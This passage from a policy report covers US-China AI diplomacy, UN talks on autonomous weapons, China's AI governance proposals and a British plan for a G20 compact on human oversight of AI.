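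So far the United States and China have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep people involved in some military decisions. They have not agreed to limit AI training or the speed of progress, the two limits that would slow a race. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together.

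### Wider negotiations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, under a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons. An expert group has been drafting a text that would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest. The group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 16 to 20, 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a new protocol. Even if countries agreed to negotiate one, bargaining and ratification would take years. In late 2025 more than 150 countries supported a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

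China says it supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defines very narrowly. To count, a weapon must be lethal, act without any human involvement, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed what people expect. The ban would not cover Ukraine's drone swarms or most of what the People's Liberation Army is trying to buy. American policy would also allow a great deal of autonomy. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each attack.

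China's broader proposals stress equal access. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed exclusive blocs and technological monopolies, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely home. Poorer countries have reason to like these proposals, which offer training and technology without asking them to support a coalition of democracies. The proposals also suit China, which would benefit from any rule against export controls. Neither provided for inspections of the largest training runs. A test of China's seriousness about safety is whether it offers to admit inspectors if the United States does the same.

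On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so the compact could include governments that a coalition of democracies would leave out. But the G20 has no inspectors and cannot compel its members, and independent checks would be the hardest part to reconcile with Trump's opposition to global rules.

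Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce lasts only until January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so a tariff dispute may soon threaten their AI talks.
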